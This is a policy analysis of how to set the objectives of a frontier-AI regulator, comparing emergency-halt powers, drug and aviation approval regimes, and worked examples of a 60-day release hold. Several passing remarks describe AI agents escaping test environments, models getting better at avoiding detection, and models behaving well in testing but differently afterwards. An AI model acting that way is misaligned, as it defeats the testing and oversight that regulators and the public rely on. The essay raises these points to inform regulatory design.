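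The blueprint also settles the burden of proof. When a developer and the regulator disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, work on the model should stop until they resolve the dispute. The regulator would consider what other companies have shown to be feasible when setting standards, but could require more than that, whereas American rules on workplace toxins are limited to what is feasible. ARI hopes to support "responsible innovation", but its plan doesn't require anyone to weigh the benefits that a halt would delay.

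Anthropic's confidential draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October, gives the government the weakest position in an emergency. Officials could block a model only by showing a court that it presented an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Evaluators would need no licence. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part that would override some state laws, because its wording was "not precise enough".

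The three emergency powers differ mainly in what happens while the facts are uncertain. Under Anthropic's draft, the model stays available until the government persuades a judge. Under ARI's plan, an order takes effect at once but lapses after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it. Under the FRONTIER Act, an order can last for weeks before any court may review it, except on constitutional grounds. Anthropic's draft is the most likely to result in action that comes too late if the danger is real, while the FRONTIER Act could keep a useful model from the public the longest over a false alarm.

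Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his own outline in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. He also suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one, though he opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". The outline covers a regulator's powers, which a legislature could give either to a safety-only agency or to one that also promotes AI.

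### Placing the texts on the scale

In the table, an equal duty means the text includes both safety and promotion without ranking them. "Unsettled" means the published proposal leaves the regulator's purposes undecided.

| Body or proposal | Home | Can it stop a model? | Closest step | Who must weigh lost benefits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | European Commission | Yes | Equal duty | Courts, if a developer sues |
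| South Korea's AI law | Science ministry | It can order violations to stop | Equal duty | No one named |
| Japan's AI law | Cabinet | No | Promotion, with little regulation | No one named |
| UK AI Security Institute | Science department | No | Safety alone | No one |
| US testing centre | Commerce Department | No | Equal duty | No one |
| Great American AI Act draft | Commerce Department | No | Equal duty | Private verifiers |
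| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Department | Yes, in an emergency | Safety with costs considered | Private verifiers, but not for emergency orders |
| Gottheimer–Lawler bill | Commerce Department and National Security Agency | Yes, if the review is on time | Safety alone | No one named |
| Sanders–Casar bill | New department | Yes | Safety alone | No one named |
| Hassabis's standards body | Industry-funded body | Eventually | Unsettled | Unsettled |
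| ARI's blueprint | Possibly the Commerce Department | Yes | Safety alone | No one |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Unsettled | Only through a court | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| Amodei's outline | Unsettled | Yes | Unsettled | Unsettled |

The FRONTIER Act is the hardest to classify. Its verifiers weigh benefits against risks, so it looks like a safety law that considers costs, but its emergency power is closer to a safety-only mandate. Under the Gottheimer–Lawler bill, reviewers look only at safety, although a deadline limits how long they can delay a release.

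The scale also leaves out the duties of the department to which a regulator belongs. By law, the Commerce Department must "foster, promote, and develop the foreign and domestic commerce" of the United States. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary for AI Security and could issue an emergency order whether or not the Under Secretary agreed. Japan's nuclear safety agency was in a similar position before the Fukushima accident. The bill doesn't specify how the Secretary should reconcile the department's general duty to promote commerce with the power to halt one of the country's most valuable products.

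## Whether a frontier-AI regulator should promote beneficial deployment

If Congress lets the Commerce Department halt AI models, the department's general duty to promote commerce could influence those decisions by default. Legislators could instead specify in the regulator's objectives whether it should help useful AI reach the public or only stop dangerous AI.

The choice became more pressing in May 2026, when Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order that would require advanced models to be "proven safe" before release, as drugs are. The White House later appeared to soften that position, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026).

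### The case for a duty to promote

Neil Chilson, a former acting chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, answered Hassett with the history of beta blockers, a class of heart medicine. In *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* (2026), he writes that the FDA approved the beta blocker propranolol three years after it became available in Europe, and took another ten years to approve it for high blood pressure. By the estimates he cites, such delays cause thousands of deaths a year. He thinks delaying an AI model could do even more harm, because people would have used it for many purposes, from reading medical scans to detecting fraud. A model may also be out of date within 10 to 15 months, so a 60-day wait could take up 13 to 20 per cent of its useful life.

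But people can keep using the previous model while they wait. A 60-day delay deprives them only of the new model's improvements, whereas heart patients went without a new kind of treatment for years.

Chilson also argues that officials are too cautious because nobody blames them for the "invisible graveyard" of people who died waiting. A duty to promote deployment would give officials a reason to count those deaths, but it would not remove their fear of scandal. The Commerce Department's duty to promote commerce did not stop it from forcing Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026. One later returned with safeguards that limited what it could do. The duty also did not make officials explain themselves. The Cato Institute complained that nobody knew what had made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough.

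Strong models can help defenders as well as attackers. A hospital that can use a new model before criminals do could find and fix flaws in its own software. If the regulator keeps the model from everyone, the hospital stays exposed, and criminals may get a similar model elsewhere. Chilson therefore wants defenders to have early access. But this is a safety argument. To prevent attacks, even a regulator with no duty to promote anything could give hospitals access while general release is on hold, whereas a general release would give criminals the model on the same day as hospitals.

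A regulator that politicians see as hostile may not last, and industry has considerable political influence. According to *Free to Build*, a newsletter article from June 2026, the White House reportedly shelved a draft order with 90-day reviews after Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg lobbied against it, and adopted a voluntary 30-day window instead. A promotion duty might win the regulator some allies. But the US testing centre already has "innovation" in its name and is tasked with helping industry, and neither has brought it much money. A statute and a secure budget would probably protect a regulator better than a promotion duty. Transformer argues that putting the testing centre in statute would at least make it harder for a hostile administration to dismantle.

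Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, expects lawyers, media companies, schools and the health-care industry to lobby for restrictions on AI because it threatens their income. A central regulator would give them all one place to lobby. They might demand, for example, that a licensed professional check any AI output that competes with professionals' work. A duty to promote beneficial deployment would help officials refuse. So would a narrow safety remit, since a regulator that may act only against catastrophes has no power to protect lawyers from competition. Ball thinks these conflicts are political and that legislatures should therefore settle them, a view that counts against asking any regulator to weigh them.

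### The case against

In *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (The National Interest, 2025), Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic recommend modeling AI regulation on the 1954 law that opened nuclear power to private companies, because it combined a single federal regulator with encouragement for business.

AI companies do not need encouragement to invest, unlike nuclear companies, which were slow to invest at first. The strictest tier of the FRONTIER Act covers only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years, according to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*. AI companies also have political support. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri 2025) recounts that the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in 2025, though it never became law. The federal government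 has since opposed states' attempts to regulate frontier AI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Having the regulator promote AI as well would add little to this support, and it would weaken one of the few public bodies with a reason to resist the industry.

Defenders of a promotion duty can reply that these promoters want sales or national advantage, which may not benefit the public. A small clinic waiting for a better diagnostic tool has no lobbyist. That is a good reason for someone in government to represent the clinic's interests, but the regulator doesn't have to be the one to do it.

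Deployments are also easier to count than averted disasters, so under the multitask model officials would drift towards clearing AI models. But AI produces more warning signs than nuclear power, because agents escape their test environments much more often than reactors melt down. A legislature could require the regulator to publish such incidents alongside its waiting times. This would help as long as developers reported them honestly and the regulator could tell a safer model from one that had become better at avoiding detection.

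Some harms may be impossible to undo. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) warn in *An FDA for AI?* that the most severe risks may create conditions that are hard to escape. A drug regulator can order a dangerous pill off the shelves, and a company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off. But nobody can recall a model once strangers have copied its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A regulator can therefore reverse a decision to delay a model, but not a decision to allow its open release.

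Waiting can also do permanent harm, since a patient who dies during a hold doesn't benefit from the release. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Amodei opposes a general pause partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. How much a short hold matters to that race is disputed. Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months, and concludes that speed doesn't produce a lasting lead. The narrowing gap also weakens the case for a hold, which protects the public only until somebody else releases an equally dangerous model.

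A regulator would need the developers' help to understand their models. Nguyen and colleagues observe that the people who can properly test frontier models increasingly work in the private sector, and Ball notes that officials find it hard not to defer to companies that know more than they do. A promotion duty would make deference easier to defend, since officials could cite the public benefit. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* accepts that developers' expertise should inform the rules, but argues that those who might gain from weak oversight cannot write them.

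Removing the promotion mandate wouldn't solve this problem, since the FAA deferred to Boeing over the 737 MAX long after it lost its duty to promote air commerce. Nguyen and colleagues suggest more direct remedies, such as a career path for evaluators that doesn't just lead to a job at a developer. They would also have companies commit money and model access in the same multiyear agreements, so that neither could be quietly withdrawn.

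The public may not trust approvals from a regulator that also promotes the product. Eighty per cent of American adults want the government to regulate AI safety even if progress slows, according to Lawfare. Nguyen and colleagues point to credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. However, more and more Americans flew during the 38 years when the FAA had to promote aviation. A good safety record can probably make up for a mandate to promote, but a new AI regulator won't have a safety record.

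### What carries over from drugs and aircraft

People who want "an FDA for AI" usually mean what Carpenter and Ezell call approval regulation, in which the regulator requires a company to test its product and uses the results to decide whether the company may sell it. This veto power makes companies test more than they otherwise would. It also gives them a reason to behave well between applications, because most of their future profit depends on products the regulator has not yet approved.

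The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) adds that nobody knew much about how drugs worked until companies had to produce evidence to sell them. Large technology firms often treat fines as a routine expense, and penalties after the fact were also weak in the early days of drug regulation. According to Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*, government chemists found in 1916 that Clark Stanley's "snake oil" was mostly mineral oil, and he paid a $20 fine.

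Approval works for drugs partly because of conditions that frontier AI doesn't yet meet:

| What approval needs | Drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A stable product | A molecule | A model that developers and users keep modifying |
| Known companies | A sponsor files each application | A few large developers, but many firms that adapt their models |
| Measurable risks | Known side effects, seen in large trials | Possible catastrophes that have never happened |
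| Visible testing | Registered trials in hospitals | Mostly tests inside the company |
| Visible development | Hard to sell a new drug in secret | Large training runs are detectable, small modifications may not be |

Carpenter and Ezell think measuring catastrophic risk is perhaps the most important problem. Testers tend to look for dangers they have already imagined. Before 2008, for example, financial regulators ran stress tests that did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Unlike a drug molecule, a model might also behave well during testing and differently afterwards.

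Enforcement is difficult even for drugs. Five years after the FDA approved a group of drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to carry out follow-up studies. American agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, and no comparable workforce exists for AI.

Later proposals deal with some of these difficulties. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) and Ball would regulate the developer instead of each model, so officials wouldn't have to decide when an updated model counts as a new one. Nguyen and colleagues would certify a company's processes and monitor them continuously, because a certificate for one version soon goes out of date. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* recommends giving officials wide powers to gather information and use their judgement, like those of bank supervisors. But it recommends this only where nothing else can achieve the goal,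 because the approach gives a lot of power to officials who may be hard to hold to account.

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes the closest copy of aircraft regulation. A developer would need permission before a large training run. During training, it would agree with the regulator on a list of safety requirements and an experiment to test each one. It could release the model only after passing, and under stated conditions. The proposal cites American commercial aviation's record of two deaths since 2010, which no longer holds after the January 2025 collision near Washington, although flying remains very safe. A harder problem is that AI lacks the century of experience that taught aircraft engineers what belongs on the list. *Certified Safe* counts writing a complete list for AI, and finding reliable experiments for it, among its five main challenges.

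Neither analogy gives much support to a duty to promote. The FDA can weigh benefits because a company must prove that its drug works, and the trial measures benefit and harm in the same patients. No trial can measure how a general-purpose model will benefit the public, so an AI regulator would have to rely largely on forecasts, many of them from the developer. A patient who takes a risky drug hopes to benefit from it, but an AI catastrophe could kill people who never used the model. Aircraft crashes can also kill people on the ground, and certifiers mostly avoid estimating benefits by checking whether a design meets the standards.

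In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei prefers the aviation model. He wants compulsory testing for four dangers (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three) and would let the government block a model only for these dangers. He worries more about slow regulation of what AI helps to invent. New drugs typically take seven or eight years to get through regulators in the United States or Europe, and he expects AI to send them many more. If he is right, drug regulators will delay much of AI's benefit, and giving the AI regulator a duty to promote deployment won't shorten that delay.

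### Whether safety rules slow innovation

Some writers doubt that safety and promotion conflict much. Abiri argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty, that companies report faster development under well-designed governance, and that environmental standards helped create electric-car makers such as Tesla. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) cites aviation, which became more than 1,000 times safer as its rules grew stricter. By contrast, *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, from the free-market think tank AEI, blames European technology rules for delaying products and discouraging investment.

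The aviation example shows that an industry can grow under strict rules, but not that aviation grew as fast as it would have under looser ones. As Abiri acknowledges, much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns the environment. A carmaker that has to cut emissions can keep selling cars while it redesigns the engine, but a developer under a hold can't sell the new model. The American drug law of 1962, which stopped companies from selling a new drug until it was approved, is a closer parallel, and it seems to have reduced the number of new drugs.

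Even so, a few weeks' delay need not seriously harm a developer. Amodei says Anthropic has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Strict rules in one country also don't always drive business to more lenient ones. Carpenter and Ezell note that Europe once had weaker drug standards than the United States and moved towards the American approach, rather than the reverse.

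Some safety measures place little burden on developers. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock recommend protecting whistleblowers, requiring developers to report information to the government, and building up government expertise before it is urgently needed. They expect these steps to have a negligible effect on innovation. LawAI, a legal research institute, acknowledges in a summary that other safety measures have real downsides. A regulator would have good reason to adopt the less burdensome measures whatever its objectives were. Its objectives matter when a safety measure means giving up significant benefits, such as when the regulator delays a valuable model.

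### Four draft objectives

A legislature could choose among these wordings:

| Draft objective | Wording |
|---|---|
| Safety alone | "The regulator shall protect the public from catastrophic harm caused by frontier AI." |
| Safety, with lost benefits published | The same, plus "It shall publish, with each restriction, an estimate of the benefits that the restriction delays or prevents." |
| No-unnecessary-limit clause, ranked below safety | The same as safety alone, plus "Subject to that duty, it shall not limit the use of frontier AI more than safety requires." |
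| Equal duty to promote | "The regulator shall protect the public from catastrophic harm caused by frontier AI and promote its beneficial deployment." |

The campaign group ControlAI has proposed a regulator with a safety-only mandate. The regulator would license developers to ensure that models "do not pose risks to the American public or national security". Read literally, that standard would rule out every model, because every model poses some risk. A safety-only law therefore needs to specify how much risk matters, as the word "catastrophic" does here.

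### A 60-day hold

Imagine that a developer is ready to release a new model. The regulator could hold it back for 60 days of further testing. The public would lose $2 billion of benefits, and the chance that the model causes a catastrophe costing $1 trillion would fall. The hold is worthwhile if:

reduction in probability × $1 trillion > $2 billion

It breaks even when the probability falls by 0.2 percentage points, or one chance in 500.

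| Fall in the chance of catastrophe | Expected harm averted | Gain or loss after $2 billion of lost benefits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 percentage points | $0.1 billion | Loss of $1.9 billion |
| 0.2 percentage points | $2 billion | None |
| 1 percentage point | $10 billion | Gain of $8 billion |

A regulator charged with **safety alone** could order the hold in all three cases, because each hold reduces the chance of catastrophe. Its objective would not stop it from ordering another 60 days to reduce that chance by another hundredth of a point. It might decline if it thought the reduction too small to matter, but it would not consider the $2 billion.

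**Safety, with lost benefits published.** The regulator would have the same legal power, but it would have to publish the $2 billion figure for lost benefits. If the hold lowered the risk by only 0.01 points, critics could work out that it gave up $20 in benefits for every dollar of harm it averted. Officials would then have a reason to drop the hold before they had to defend it. If the hold lowered the risk by a full point, the published figure would help officials defend it, because the harm averted would be five times the cost.

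A no-unnecessary-limit clause would require the regulator to look for a milder way to get the same protection. If it could let hospitals and security teams use the model during the 60 days without adding to the risk, cutting the lost benefits to $1.5 billion, the clause would require it to do so. But the clause wouldn't require the regulator to weigh safety against benefits. If only a full hold would work, the regulator could impose one that lowered the risk by just 0.01 points, since it could say that safety required it.

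If officials had an equal duty to promote deployment and weighed both sides correctly, they would order the hold if it lowered the risk by a full point and reject it if it lowered the risk by only 0.01 points. A safety regulator that had to consider costs would make the same decisions without a duty to promote. But officials with an equal duty might count the lost benefits twice. The hold would then have to avert $4 billion of harm, so they would reject any hold that lowered the risk by less than 0.4 points, including some that were worth having.

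The $2 billion figure needs as much scrutiny as the risk. If customers would spend half of that money on a rival's model with similar public benefits, the public loses only $1 billion and the hold breaks even at 0.1 points. The hold also protects people only if testers can find a danger within 60 days and the developer can fix it or withhold the model.

### When nobody knows the probability

The example is easy because it supplies the probabilities, but in practice experts could disagree about them by a factor of 100. Suppose they agree that the true reduction is either 0.01 points or a full point. The hold is then worthwhile on average if the chance that the higher figure is right exceeds about 19 per cent. An expert who put that chance at 15 per cent would release the model, and one who put it at 25 per cent would hold it back. No obvious test could settle which of them was right.

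The law then needs a rule for cases where neither side can prove its claim. In the next table, the evidence is too poor to rule out either no reduction or a reduction of a full point.

| Draft objective | If the regulator must prove the hold is justified | If the developer must prove it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Safety alone | Release | Hold |
| Safety, with lost benefits published | Release | Hold |
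| No-unnecessary-limit clause | Release | Hold, unless the developer can show that a milder measure works as well |
| Equal duty to promote | Release | Hold |

The outcome depends almost entirely on the burden of proof, but the objective matters again when the evidence is better. If the regulator could prove a reduction of 0.01 points but no more, it could justify the hold under a safety-only objective but not under an equal duty, because it could show only $0.1 billion of averted harm against $2 billion of lost benefits.

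Requiring AI systems to be "proven safe", in Hassett's phrase, puts the whole burden of proof on the developer. But *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article that supports the FRONTIER Act, admits that nobody can yet say when testers have done enough to call a system safe. A developer that had to prove safety might therefore never be able to release anything.

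The FRONTIER Act's emergency power tends to favor deployment because it covers only an "imminent catastrophic risk". A judge might well decide that one chance in 100 of catastrophe is not imminent, even if removing that risk would avert $10 billion of expected harm at a cost of $2 billion. A demanding legal test can therefore have much the same effect as putting the burden of proof on the regulator.

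A legislature could make the burden of proof depend on how long the regulator holds the model. For the first 60 days, the regulator would need only a reasonable suspicion, and after that it would have to show that a longer hold was justified. Testers will probably find the most obvious faults first, so a second 60 days would tend to reduce the risk by less than the first while costing the public another $2 billion. But an understaffed regulator might run out of time before it understood a dangerous model, so it would need enough staff to meet the deadline.

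### Giving promotion to another body

A government could make the regulator responsible only for safety and give another body the job of promoting deployment. An office in the finance ministry, for example, could have ten days to object to a hold on a model's release. It would estimate what users were losing and propose milder measures, and the regulator would have to reply in writing. The hold would stay in force until the dispute was settled, so an objection wouldn't cause a dangerous model to be released by default.

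In the 60-day example, the office might suggest early access for hospitals and security teams. If the regulator agreed on the twentieth day, those groups would have the model for the remaining 40 days of the hold. The office could also press the drug regulator to prepare for the many new medicines that Amodei expects, which an AI safety regulator would have no power to do.

The two bodies would still need someone else to settle their disputes, or the regulator would be judging its own case. A minister or a small cabinet committee could decide, but politicians may be too slow for a 60-day hold and too eager for growth. It would make more sense to involve them only when the regulator wanted to extend a hold, because by then more money would be at stake and they would have more evidence.

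The office could easily become another advocate for the largest developers, because they would be its best source of figures. The law should therefore require it to represent users and smaller competitors. The office should also have access to the regulator's findings but not to the models. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with early access to every developer's models would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, and a second body with the same access would give them another way in.

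### What courts could enforce

A court reviewing a hold under a safety-only objective would ask whether the evidence supported the regulator's finding of danger. It would probably refuse to consider arguments about cost, as the Supreme Court did in the case on air-quality standards, so the developer could win only by challenging the evidence.

The **no-unnecessary-limit clause** would let the developer also argue that a milder measure would have worked. American judges would decide for themselves what "more than safety requires" means, because the Supreme Court ended deference to agencies' readings of unclear laws in 2024. They would still be reluctant to overrule the regulator's technical judgements about which measures work. The clause would help the developer most if the regulator had never considered an alternative the developer had proposed.

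A duty to promote beneficial deployment that ranked equally with safety would be the hardest to enforce, because judges would have no rule for which goal takes priority. A court could check that officials had considered both goals and given reasons, but it might accept almost any balance between them.

Under either a no-unnecessary-limit clause or an equal duty, lawsuits would also tend to push the regulator toward fewer restrictions. A developer under a hold can easily show that it is losing money, which gives it the right to sue. Someone who fears that the regulator allowed the release of a dangerous model would struggle to show a concrete injury before a catastrophe happened. Judges would therefore hear mostly from companies that objected to restrictions.

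Developers may be able to sue without relying on the regulator's objectives. Chilson argues that an AI model's output is partly protected as speech, so requiring approval before release could be unconstitutional however a legislature words the regulator's mandate.

A short hold limits what any court can do, because 60 days will often pass before a judge rules. This delay least affects a **duty to publish lost benefits**, because a judge can see at once whether the regulator has produced the estimate, and can order it to do so without lifting the hold or deciding how dangerous the model is.
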